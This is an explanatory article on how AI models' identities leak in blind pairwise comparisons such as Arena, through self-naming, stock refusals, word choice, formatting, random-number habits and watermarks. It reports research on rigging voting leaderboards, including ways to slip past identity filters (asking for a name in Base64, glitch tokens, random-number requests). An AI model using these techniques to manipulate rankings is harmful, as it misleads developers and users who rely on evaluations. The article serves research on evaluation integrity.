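# How model identity leaks in blind pairwise comparisons of AI outputs

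## What blinding is for and what it takes to break it

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two AI models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The comparison is usually blind, meaning the evaluator hides which model wrote which answer until the rater has given a verdict. The method suits open-ended requests, such as a cover letter or advice on a lease, which have no answer key and where two people might score the same answer quite differently. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose it in *Chatbot Arena* for roughly that reason. They could not hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard, but could ask each person which answer was better.

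Blinding keeps what a rater already believes about the models from influencing the verdict. Removing the models' names may not be enough, because models also differ in wording, layout, refusals and speed, and a rater who knows those habits may work out which model wrote which output. Any feature that helps a rater identify the model is an identity cue. Some evaluators anticipate this problem. In *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for professional work, the instructions to the model acting as rater include the line "Never infer model identity from style, filenames, metadata, or self-description".

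### One comparison, step by step

The best-known version runs on Arena, a public voting site earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for one or continues the conversation until one seems better. The interface that Chiang and colleagues described also has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote, and votes cast after that point do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site combines the vote with all the earlier ones to calculate the models' scores.

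Raters can be members of the public, paid annotators, specialists or language models. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real occupational tasks, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. A language model used as a rater is called a judge model. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compared AI systems' work with a human expert's, with the positions balanced so that neither side benefited from its placement. A judge model can also rate its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, eight models ranked sets of answers that included their own, and the rankings showed a bias towards the models' own answers even with the names hidden.

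Careful raters often disagree even when blinding holds. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students relabel a sample of battles blind, using a search engine to check facts. The students agreed with the public's votes 73% to 83% of the time. They agreed with each other 90% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo faced a much weaker model, and 79% when it faced a closer rival. The GDPval experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. So a sizeable share of comparisons could go either way, and a hint of authorship is most likely to change the choice in those. This also means that bias can't be identified from a single odd vote, only from many votes taken together.

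### From votes to scores

To turn votes into a ranking, evaluators mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assigns each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns a difference in strength into a probability. Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the odds of A winning are e raised to the power βA − βB. A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote is a row with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so the regression gives less weight to each vote from a frequently shown pair.

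Only differences in β matter, so the evaluator can choose a convenient scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of the French government's arena Compar:IA, uses the common one, 1000 + 400 × β / ln 10. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means that the stronger model should win 64% of the time. The study drops ties, while *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side.

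The formula extends easily to things other than the models' strength:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·Δf).

Here Δf is the difference between the two answers in some measured feature, and γ is how strongly the votes follow that feature. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four such terms, for length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divide each difference by the sum of the two values, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. With these terms included, the fitted β is meant to express how a model would fare if both answers had the same length and formatting. This method, called style control, changed the order of models in Arena's ranking.

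Much depends on these numbers. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models on 9.24 million votes. Developers also test unreleased models there under codenames. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company collects at least 1,000 votes on such a model, usually more, and then shares the results privately with the developer. Arena tells voters in its FAQ that they can influence which models are released.

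Developers can also use verdicts to train chatbots. They can fit a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a rater would pick, and then train a chatbot to give answers that the network scores highly. Huang and colleagues used the votes more directly. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, received the votes that people had cast on it, and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten chatbots narrowed their style-adjusted gap to a reference model. The median answer from the chatbot that gained most grew from 61 tokens to 508. Using votes as feedback passes on whatever influenced the voters, so if some voters chose a maker they thought they recognised, that preference also affects the next model.

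### Three links

A leak distorts a score only if the answers contain a cue that differs between models, that cue leads the rater to believe a particular model wrote the answer, and that belief changes the verdict.

A voter's belief about which model wrote an answer can break blinding even if it is wrong. A voter who mistakes an unknown model for a favourite is still voting for a reason unrelated to the answer. Such mistakes mostly cancel out if they fall evenly across models, but not if one model has picked up another's style.

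Each link needs its own evidence. If a program can identify a text's author, a cue exists, but a hurried voter may not notice it. Asking people to guess the author tests whether they pick up on the cue. Testing whether their belief about the author affects their verdicts requires comparing verdicts on the same answers with and without names. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports such an experiment, in which people chose which of two literary passages better matched a given style. They chose the AI-written passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time with correct labels. Because the labels reveal authorship outright, the drop of 7.5 percentage points isolates the effect of knowing it. That drop may overstate the effect to expect in an arena, since many people have stronger feelings about human versus machine than about one AI company versus another.

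A made-up example shows how the links combine. Models A and B are equally good, so each wins half of their comparisons when no rater recognises either model. If 30% of raters recognise A and choose it 70% of the time, while the rest still split evenly, A wins 56% of the comparisons.

P(A wins) = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.56

Lead = 400 × log₁₀(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 42 points

On Arena's text leaderboard of November 22, the first-place model had 1,527 points and the fifteenth-place model had 1,493, a gap of 34. A spurious 42 points would move the fifteenth-place model past the leader. Recognition by far fewer raters would matter at the top, where 7 points separated first from second. If 5% of raters recognised A and reacted in the same way, A would win 51% of the time, which is worth about 7 points.

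In general, if a share r of raters recognise A and choose it with probability c, then

P(A wins) = ½ + r × (c − ½).

A wins half the time if no rater recognises it (r = 0), or if the raters who recognise it choose it only half the time (c = ½), even if that is every rater. The shift away from 50% is the product r(c − ½), so A also wins 56% of the time when 60% of raters recognise it and choose it 60% of the time. A high recognition rate alone therefore doesn't show how far a ranking has moved.

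The example is deliberately one-sided. The number c is an average. If half of the raters who recognise A favour it and the other half penalise it to the same degree, c stays at one half and the score is still correct, even though many individual verdicts were not based on the answers. Raters who recognise B and favour it push the score towards B. The score is distorted when one maker is easier to recognise than its rivals or better liked by those who recognise it.

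### Style, author and merit

A comparison site records identical votes even when people choose the same answer for different reasons. Suppose three voters compare two answers about how to get back a rental deposit, and all choose the one with bold headings and a numbered list. One finds it easier to scan. Another trusts it because they think it looks like the assistant they pay for at work. The third notices that the list mentions a legal deadline that the other answer missed.

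Only the voter who guessed at the author bypassed the blinding. Liking headings is a preference about the answer itself, so hiding names wouldn't remove it and shouldn't. Whether an evaluator wants to reward that preference is a separate question. The vote based on the deadline is the kind that blind comparisons are meant to collect.

Experiments could separate these motives. Removing the formatting but keeping the words would take away the reason for the vote of someone who wanted an answer that was easy to scan. Putting another company's name on the same text should sway only the voter who cared about the author. Checking the deadline against the law settles whether the answer was better on that point. Vote logs contain no such tests, only which models were compared, what each wrote and which one won.

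Adding features to the Bradley-Terry fit is only a limited correction for recognition. If A always writes in bold and B never does, Δf is the same in every comparison between them, so those votes alone cannot distinguish a preference for bold from a difference in strength. The fit can estimate γ after allowing for each model's strength because formatting also varies among answers by the same model. But a model is recognisable largely by what stays constant across its answers, so much of the effect of recognition will end up in β, where it is indistinguishable from ability. In the example above, the regression would give a gap of 0.24 in β between two equally good models, and adding a length term would not remove that gap unless recognition varied with length.

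The opposite error is just as possible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and note that writing out the reasoning in an answer may make it both longer and better. In that case, adjusting for length removes credit the model earned. Zilinskas and colleagues likewise warn against reading the adjusted β as a measure of skill alone.

For the same reason, it is not enough to find that authorship predicts the verdict. If some models write better descriptions than others, their names ought to predict the labels, just as a Bradley-Terry ranking predicts verdicts from names alone. *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preference data on descriptions of emotion, found that a simple predictor given only the name of the model behind each description scored 65.5, against 56.1 for one given only the lengths. The audit's results are more telling for pairs where the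 usual favourite was the wrong choice. Judge models trained on the data sided with the favourite in 63% to 80% of these pairs and did worse than random guessing. They had learned to follow a style associated with certain authors at the expense of judging the answer itself, though a judge model could do this without forming any belief about who the author is.

Arena's own votes show the same ambiguity. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a chosen model, into blind battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that models from the same company as the earlier turns had an advantage in these battles. Visitors may have recognised the style, they may simply have liked the style of the model they had picked, or a company's models may be better at continuing a conversation that one of them began. In May Arena added a term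 to the regression to absorb the advantage, whatever its cause. This correction is right if the cause is recognition, but it removes some real merit from the score if the company's models are better at continuing the conversation.

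## Answers that name their model, and stock refusals

A voter who wants to know which models are behind a blind comparison can ask them, and chatbots often reply with their own name or their maker's. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, as part of a study of how someone might rig Arena's ranking. Anyone trying to do so must first find out whether the model they want to promote is one of the two on the screen, and asking is the easiest way.

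The team tried five questions, with 1,000 queries for each. An answer counted as an identification if it contained the name of the model (such as "Llama") or its company (such as "Meta"). The table gives the percentage of answers that counted, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Asked "Who are you?" | Asked for its model name | Asked which model it is | Asked to define its role or identity | Asked how to refer to it |
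|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93 | 100 | 93 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99 | 93 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97 | 46 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2 72B | 92 | 98 | 98 | 7 | 25 |

Asking "Who are you?" identified each of these models more than 90% of the time. The other questions were less reliable, and small changes in wording made a large difference. When asked how to refer to them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always gave a name and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. So a voter who gets no name from one question may well get one from another.

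The answers usually gave only the model's family, such as "Llama" rather than "Llama 3.1 70B". Of the 22 models in the study, seven came from OpenAI and five each from Google and Meta, so an answer that mentions OpenAI still leaves seven candidates. The percentages in the table don't reflect this, because they measure how often a model named itself, not how often a sibling's answer would be mistaken for its own. The family is enough for a voter who wants to favour a company, but not for one who wants to raise one OpenAI model above another.

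### Attributing unreleased models

Outsiders also need a company name to work out who is testing an unreleased model. These models compete on Arena under codenames, so even the reveal after the vote doesn't identify the company. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It opened each conversation with "Who are you?" or a longer version that asked for only the model's name and who trained it. Asking this also kept the script's votes out of the ranking, because Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity. As a further precaution, the script then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

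In this way the researchers attributed 64 unreleased models to ten companies. Their table, which also covers Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, lists 75. Meta alone had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Many answers were close to a fixed formula. Nine of Google's ten models replied "I am a large language model, trained by Google", which identifies the company but not which of the nine models wrote it.

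Another 14 models, with codenames such as kiwi, maxwell and pineapple, stayed unidentified. A further model, raspberry, gave no maker in most of its answers but named Amazon in three.

The accuracy of models' self-descriptions can be partly checked, because several of the researchers worked at the AI company Cohere, which had entered unreleased models of its own. Those models correctly named Cohere. But Singh and colleagues also found several entries that identified themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model and actually belonged to Arena. These were routers, systems that pass each prompt to one of several other models, so the answers may have correctly named the model that wrote them rather than the entry itself. Two Nvidia models built on Meta's Llama identified themselves as "Llama Nemotron", and a simple search for "Llama" or "Meta" would have credited them to Meta.

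### Discarding the votes

Arena discards votes from people who could have known the models' names. When it began ranking video models in 2025, voting took place on the chat platform Discord, where several people could judge the same pair of clips. The names appeared after two votes, so Arena used only the votes cast before that point. The video arena has since moved to Arena's own site, where only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

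Arena also discards conversations in which a model's identity comes out before the vote. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues did their study, Arena already removed votes from conversations that mentioned model names. In July 2025 Arena described a stronger filter, which uses a language model to flag user prompts that directly try to extract details about the model answering, such as "What is your name?". Arena drops the flagged conversations and others associated with them. The filter flagged less than 4% of all votes.

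That share is small but could still matter at the top of the ranking. Suppose that 4% of the votes on a model came from people who had asked its name, and that 70% of those people chose it, as in the made-up example earlier. If the model would otherwise win half its comparisons, leaving those votes in would add between five and six points to its score. The gap between first and second place in November 2026 was seven points. The gain would be smaller if some of the people who asked wanted to vote against the model.

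On January 13, 2026, Arena announced that a rebuilt data pipeline now applied its filters, including identity-leak detection, "more consistently across all votes". Evidently, the filters had missed some votes before. The rankings changed little, although Arena warned of larger changes for models and leaderboards with few votes. This is mildly reassuring about the older rankings, but it doesn't show the effect of the identity filter alone, because the same update changed other filters too.

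### What a name filter misses

A filter that searches answers for model names is easy to get around. Huang, Nasr and colleagues give the example of asking a model to write its name in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A filter that checks prompts could catch that request if it can detect the user's intent, but it would miss cases where a model gives its name without being asked, such as when a user requests a sample email and the model signs it "Claude".

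Some methods identify a model without using its name. A voter could test for a particular model with a glitch token, an odd string of text that makes that model behave strangely. A developer has better options for recognising its own model. It can log every answer the model produces and look up the ones that appear on Arena. It can also give the model a secret watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, or train it to respond in a particular way to a prompt that only the developer knows. A conversation that uses these methods doesn't have to look like an attempt to identify the model.

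Arena shows the models' names after every vote, so regular visitors can learn each model's habits. It draws new models for the next comparison, so knowing the last pair doesn't directly reveal the next one, but a visitor may still recognise a model by its habits. The vote counts even then, and no filter on names or prompts would detect the recognition.

### Refusals as a signature

Refusals are a promising place to look for such habits, because they are short and some models repeat them almost word for word. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, gave 510 harmful or otherwise unsuitable prompts to nine models and counted the phrases that opened the refusals. Here are the two most common openers for four of the models. The percentages are shares of all 510 prompts, including those the model answered.

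| Model | Most common opener | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | "I'm sorry" (51%) | "I'm here to" (13%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | "I apologize" (58%) | "I'm sorry" (33%) |
| Vicuna-13B | "I'm sorry" (59%) | "As an AI language model" (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | "I cannot" (54%) | "I'm happy to … However" (14%) |

Some refusal openers identify the model much better than others. Suppose a refusal comes from one of these four models, each equally likely to have received the prompt. If it begins with "I apologize", the chance that Claude wrote it is at least 92%, because the study found no GPT-4 or Vicuna refusals with that opener and Llama 3 70B used it for at most 5% of prompts. If it begins with "I'm sorry", the chances are about 41% for Vicuna, 36% for GPT-4 and 23% for Claude, which is not much better than guessing. Length also helps a little, since Claude's outright refusals were on average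 more than three times as long as GPT-4's.

These phrases also transfer easily from one model to another. After Li, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on just 50 of Claude's responses, it opened its responses to 89% of the prompts with "I apologize" instead of its usual "I cannot". A rater who had learned to associate the apology with Claude would have mistaken this Llama model for Claude nearly every time it refused.

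Refusals had changed by 2026. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the refusals by stated reason and wording. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still refused in the old way. It gave 144 refusals without a reason, and 72% of these were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 8B's stock phrase was "I can't fulfill that request", while the larger Llama 3.1 70B more often used "I can't assist with that request".

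So a refusal can sometimes distinguish two models of the same family, which asking "Who are you?" usually can't. However, the larger Llama's stock refusal is the same as GPT-4o's except that it leaves out the apology. A program would detect that difference immediately, but a person would have to know to look for it.

The newer models mostly gave reasons for refusing, and their wording varied more with the request. Bare refusals made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals but only 9% of those from GPT-5.3, released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic models apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% two years later. Claude Opus 4.6 apologised in 1% of its refusals and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 61%, so a voter who still took an apology as a sign of Claude would usually be wrong.

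More varied refusals should be harder to recognise, though that is an inference. The models still differ, but now often in how frequently a feature appears in their refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 told the user that the request was wrong in 82% of its refusals, and GPT-5.3 did so in 61%. If one of these two models wrote a refusal containing that judgement, the chance that it was Claude is only about 57%. Someone who read many refusals from the same model could do better, because the habits are stable. When Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements with 13 of the models and a partly different set of requests, the rates for each model and feature correlated at 0.977 with the first round.

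Whether a model refuses can also help identify it. Llama 3.1 8B complied, fully or in part, with 8% of the requests, and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode complied with 38%. Across all models, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could reply in about 2% of cases. If a comparison site showed the resulting error message, it would suggest that the model came from a company that runs such a filter.

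Huang, Nasr and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify a target model from its wording. Requests for something harmful, such as a plan to hack a government database, were among the prompts on which the classifiers did best. But each classifier had learned from dozens of the target's answers to the exact prompt it was tested on, and ordinary voters haven't had that practice.

None of these studies asked people to name the model behind a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues note that they examined what models write, not how users perceive it. Vote logs would be a poor substitute for such a test, because when one model refuses and the other gives a full answer, the voter has a strong reason to prefer one response regardless of which model wrote it. To isolate recognition, an experimenter could show people pairs in which both models refuse and ask which model wrote each refusal.

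## Wording, length and formatting as a signature

Most answers in a blind comparison are not refusals, and they vary too much for one stock phrase to identify the model that wrote them. But they contain many weaker signs, such as a slight overuse of some word or a habit of putting key terms in bold. A program that has seen enough of a model's answers can combine these signs to recognize the model.

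### Learning to recognise one model

To build such a program, a researcher collects answers from known models, turns each answer into numbers, fits a formula that uses those numbers to predict which model wrote the answer, and tests the formula on answers not used in the fitting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the study that asked models "Who are you?", also did this with 22 models. For each prompt and each target model, Huang, Nasr and colleagues gathered 50 answers from the target and 50 from a mix of the other models. They fitted a formula to 80% of these answers and tested it on the rest.

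Their best detector used only word counts and ignored the order of the words. It was a logistic regression, the same technique that turns votes into Bradley-Terry scores:

P(target wrote the answer) = σ(b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …).

Here n₁ is the number of times the first word on the list appears in the answer, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Words that the target uses more than its rivals get positive weights, and words that it uses less get negative ones. One word is rarely enough to identify the target, but a 300-word answer contains many words that each add a little evidence.

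The team repeated this for 200 prompts in each of several categories. On English chat prompts, a detector that knew only an answer's length was right 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the target model, against 50% for guessing. Using counts of each word raised this to between 92% and 96%. Accuracy was higher still on mathematics, code, some non-English prompts and the harmful requests mentioned earlier. Even correct solutions to a mathematics problem can differ between models, because models can set out the same working in different ways.

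An Arena voter faces a harder task, and not only because each detector had practised on the exact prompt in the test. Half of the test answers came from the target, whereas on a site with many models the target writes only a small share. Suppose that 100 models are equally likely to have written an answer, and that a detector makes the wrong call 5% of the time whoever the author is. Then

P(target | detector says "target") = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

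About five in six of its identifications would be wrong, even though the detector is 95% accurate.

### Which parts of an answer carry the signature

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five models wrote an answer. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and kept 1,000 from each for testing. One classifier, a fine-tuned language model that converts whole texts into numbers, was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simpler one, based on the frequencies of words and word pairs, was right 85.5% of the time.

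The classifiers also worked on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Sun and colleagues trained them on four smaller open models' responses (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) to one collection of prompts and tested them on responses to another. Two of the collections came from real conversations with chatbots. The classifiers were right 88% to 99% of the time. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words made almost no detectable difference, so the signature comes mainly from the model itself.

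To find which features identify a model, the researchers altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. The table gives the percentage of answers each classifier attributed to the correct model.

| What the classifier saw | Five chatbots | Four smaller open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 |
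| The same words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| The letters in random order | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| Formatting without words | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| Paraphrases | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| Chinese translations | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1 | 57.5 |
| Guessing | 20 | 25 |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify a chatbot. When the words in each answer were shuffled, the classifier still named the right chatbot 89% of the time. When the letters were shuffled, it was right 39% of the time. Letter frequencies hardly differ between models, so that result may partly reflect length, which shuffling doesn't change. Claude used the common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chatbots. ChatGPT's characteristic phrases included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude's included "according to" and "based on". Even a classifier that saw only the first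 token of each answer was right about half the time.

For the formatting test, Sun and colleagues replaced the text with "xxx" and kept only the bold, italics, headers, lists and code blocks. A program could still identify the chatbot 73% of the time. ChatGPT tended to put the key point of each list item in bold, while Claude left many answers without any bold text or headers. Yet removing the formatting and punctuation from the full text lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The different parts of the signature overlap, so a program can still identify the model when one part is hidden. When the researchers told the four smaller models to write in plain text, accuracy was still 91.4%, and when they asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, it was 93.0%. A comparison site that made all its answers equally long and equally plain would therefore still give a program plenty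 of evidence about which model wrote each one.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that much of the signature lies in meaning. That may be too strong, because both can keep the order of the points, the layout and the approximate length. The summaries isolate content better, and accuracy on them fell to 58%. This is still almost three times the rate for guessing, so the chatbots differ in content as well as style. But all these classifiers were trained on rewritten text, so the results don't show whether someone who knows a chatbot's usual style would recognise the chatbot from a paraphrase of its output.

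Much of the signature comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. When Sun and colleagues tested raw versions of the four smaller models, formatting alone identified them only 38.5% of the time. Models also take on the style of the text they are trained on. After the researchers fine-tuned raw versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier could tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%. When they fine-tuned one copy of a raw Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

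### More models, and answers from Arena itself

Arena has many more than five models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to identify which of 25 models wrote an answer, using each model's answers to 4,000 prompts. On new prompts, its first choice was right about 79% of the time, and the correct model was among its top five choices 97% of the time. Halving the number of training prompts lowered its accuracy by only two percentage points.

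Answers on a live site might differ from those that researchers generate themselves, for instance because the site adds its own instructions. So Min and colleagues also fetched answers from Arena by three of the 25 models: Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B. The classifier identified 161 of 180 answers (89%) to prompts it had not seen before and 167 of 180 (93%) to prompts from its training set, so the signature evidently survives on Arena. Accuracy across all 25 models would probably be lower than 89%, since it averaged 79% in the larger test. *InterPol* (2026), which trained its detector on deliberately similar text, also found that anonymous answers remain identifiable by more than surface cues.

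### New versions and lookalikes

A signature learned from one version of a model may not fit the next. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested this by applying Sun and colleagues' method to four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained the classifier on the oldest version in each family. It identified the right family for 99.6% of new texts by those versions, and for 95% when the type of text also changed. Accuracy fell to 72% on texts by later versions, and to 65% when the type of text changed too. Guessing would give 20%.

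More of the style persists across versions than these figures suggest. Ko and colleagues adapted a language model separately to each family's writing, then attributed each text to the family whose adapted model gave it the highest probability. They also limited how much any one token could count. This raised accuracy on later versions to 84%. A voter who knows last year's Claude may likewise be able to recognize this year's, though not always.

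By late 2026, a large language model could recognise the main companies' writing without any special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five such models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked which model had written each text, without listing candidates. The best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It named the exact model for 11% of all texts, and for just one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. So a reader can sometimes tell which company's model wrote a text without being able to tell which model it was, as with answers to "Who are you?". The texts in the study were continuous prose, and a short chat answer would offer less evidence.

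The models also had to justify their attributions. They cited punctuation habits that few readers would check, including GPT's curly quotation marks and omission of the comma before "and" in lists, Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude's spaces around dashes. They also cited differences in content, saying that in news articles GPT points out gaps in the evidence, while Gemini invents named sources and quotes.

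Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. The three best models in the study attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Using their own method, Ko and colleagues similarly found that 85% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.6 looked most like Claude's, and 91% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked most like GPT's. The only possible matches in that comparison were GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a high share doesn't mean that the styles are identical.

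One explanation is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which would pass on the style as it did in the Qwen experiment. Anthropic has accused both Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude. But a model asked to name an unfamiliar author may instead name a famous company by default. Desai and colleagues looked at the reasons given for each attribution to tell these cases apart. For most open models mistaken for Claude, the reasons included few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests they were default guesses. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, with the same dry wit as Claude. On a voting site, Kimi K3 could therefore receive votes meant for Claude.

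### Similar content in different styles

If models copy each other's styles, recognition might become harder over time. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, examined how alike models have become. They gave 279 open-ended questions to 18 models, collected at least 30 answers per model to each question, and compared the answers on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated

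N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

D_intra is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same question, and D_inter is the distance between answers to the same question by different models. D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all questions and models. If N is 1, two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, so the measure can't help identify them. If N is near 0, the measure separates the models well. For the use of headers, D_intra was 0.080, D_inter was 0.404 and D_random was 0.507, which gives N ≈ 0.24.

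N was 0.91 for overall meaning, so different models gave much the same content. It was 0.70 for the use of lists, 0.43 for length and 0.36 for bold and other emphasis. The most distinctive features were stock openings (0.12) and stock closings (0.10), such as an offer of further help. The result for openings fits the finding that a single opening token often identifies a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models shrank by 10% for overall meaning and 40% for the use of lists, but grew by 32% for length, 78% for variety of vocabulary, 85% for openings and 169% for closings. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. A model should be easier to recognise when its answers are more like each other and less like those of other models.

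The trend comes from open models, most of them fairly small, and the largest commercial models may not follow it. Still, the near-perfect results for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI show that their styles haven't converged enough to stop a program from telling them apart. The growing differences may help human voters less than they help programs. When Qiu and colleagues had people rate how similar pairs of answers were in form, the ratings depended most on lists, length, headers and paragraphs, and only weakly on openings, closings and vocabulary.

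### Identifying a model from single words and numbers

Even one-word answers can identify a model. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models questions such as "Name a color" and found that they tend to give the same answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used the exceptions to tell models apart. A model that answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender" is likely to do so again. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then attributed a new set of answers to the model most likely to have produced it. This method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from one answer to each of forty questions. Accuracy fell to 55% with ten questions and 28% with five. Adding a short system prompt, an instruction that the user doesn't see, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

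Random numbers can also help identify a model, because models don't choose them very randomly. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Bruckner asked models thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks of this kind in four languages and measured the distance between answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

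These distributions can expose a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Using all forty combinations of task and language, Bruckner could set a threshold that rejected 7.3% of honest claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. Identifying an unknown model's family was harder, and choosing the family of the model with the most similar answers was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

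Measuring a distribution takes many answers, but an Arena voter sees only one answer from each model to a given prompt. A single 42 could come from Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o or many other models. The voter could ask more questions in the same conversation, but earlier answers might influence later ones, whereas the researchers asked each question separately.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, avoided this problem by asking for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in one reply. Their classifier identified the model from how often each number appeared and which numbers followed which. With one reply, it identified the correct model among 51 candidates 92.7% of the time, and with four replies, 97.1%. The test covered only those 51 models, so a voter who used the classifier on any other model would get a wrong name.

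Few people would judge a chatbot by its random numbers, so this method matters mainly for deliberate manipulation. A request for random numbers doesn't mention the model, so it could well get past Arena's filter for identity questions.

### Watermarks

A developer can also add a signature on purpose. In a common kind of text watermark, a secret key determines which half of the vocabulary to favour for each token, and the model picks from that half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In an unmarked answer of 200 tokens, about 100 will be favoured. A watermark might raise this to 120, a count that an unmarked answer would reach only about once in 350 times. The test is more reliable on longer answers.

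Ordinary raters don't seem to react to the pattern a watermark leaves in text. In *TextSeal* (2026), annotators compared watermarked and unmarked answers to 6,000 questions in five languages, without knowing which was which. They showed no significant preference in any language. Outsiders also can't easily use the watermark to recognise the model, because they would need to know how it works. Huang, Nasr and colleagues note that developers typically don't disclose this.

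## Waiting time and the interface

A voter can learn something about a model before reading its answer, because models differ in how long they take to start and how fast they write. Language models produce text one token at a time, and chat sites usually stream it, showing each piece as it arrives. On Arena, both answers load side by side, so a voter can compare their speeds.

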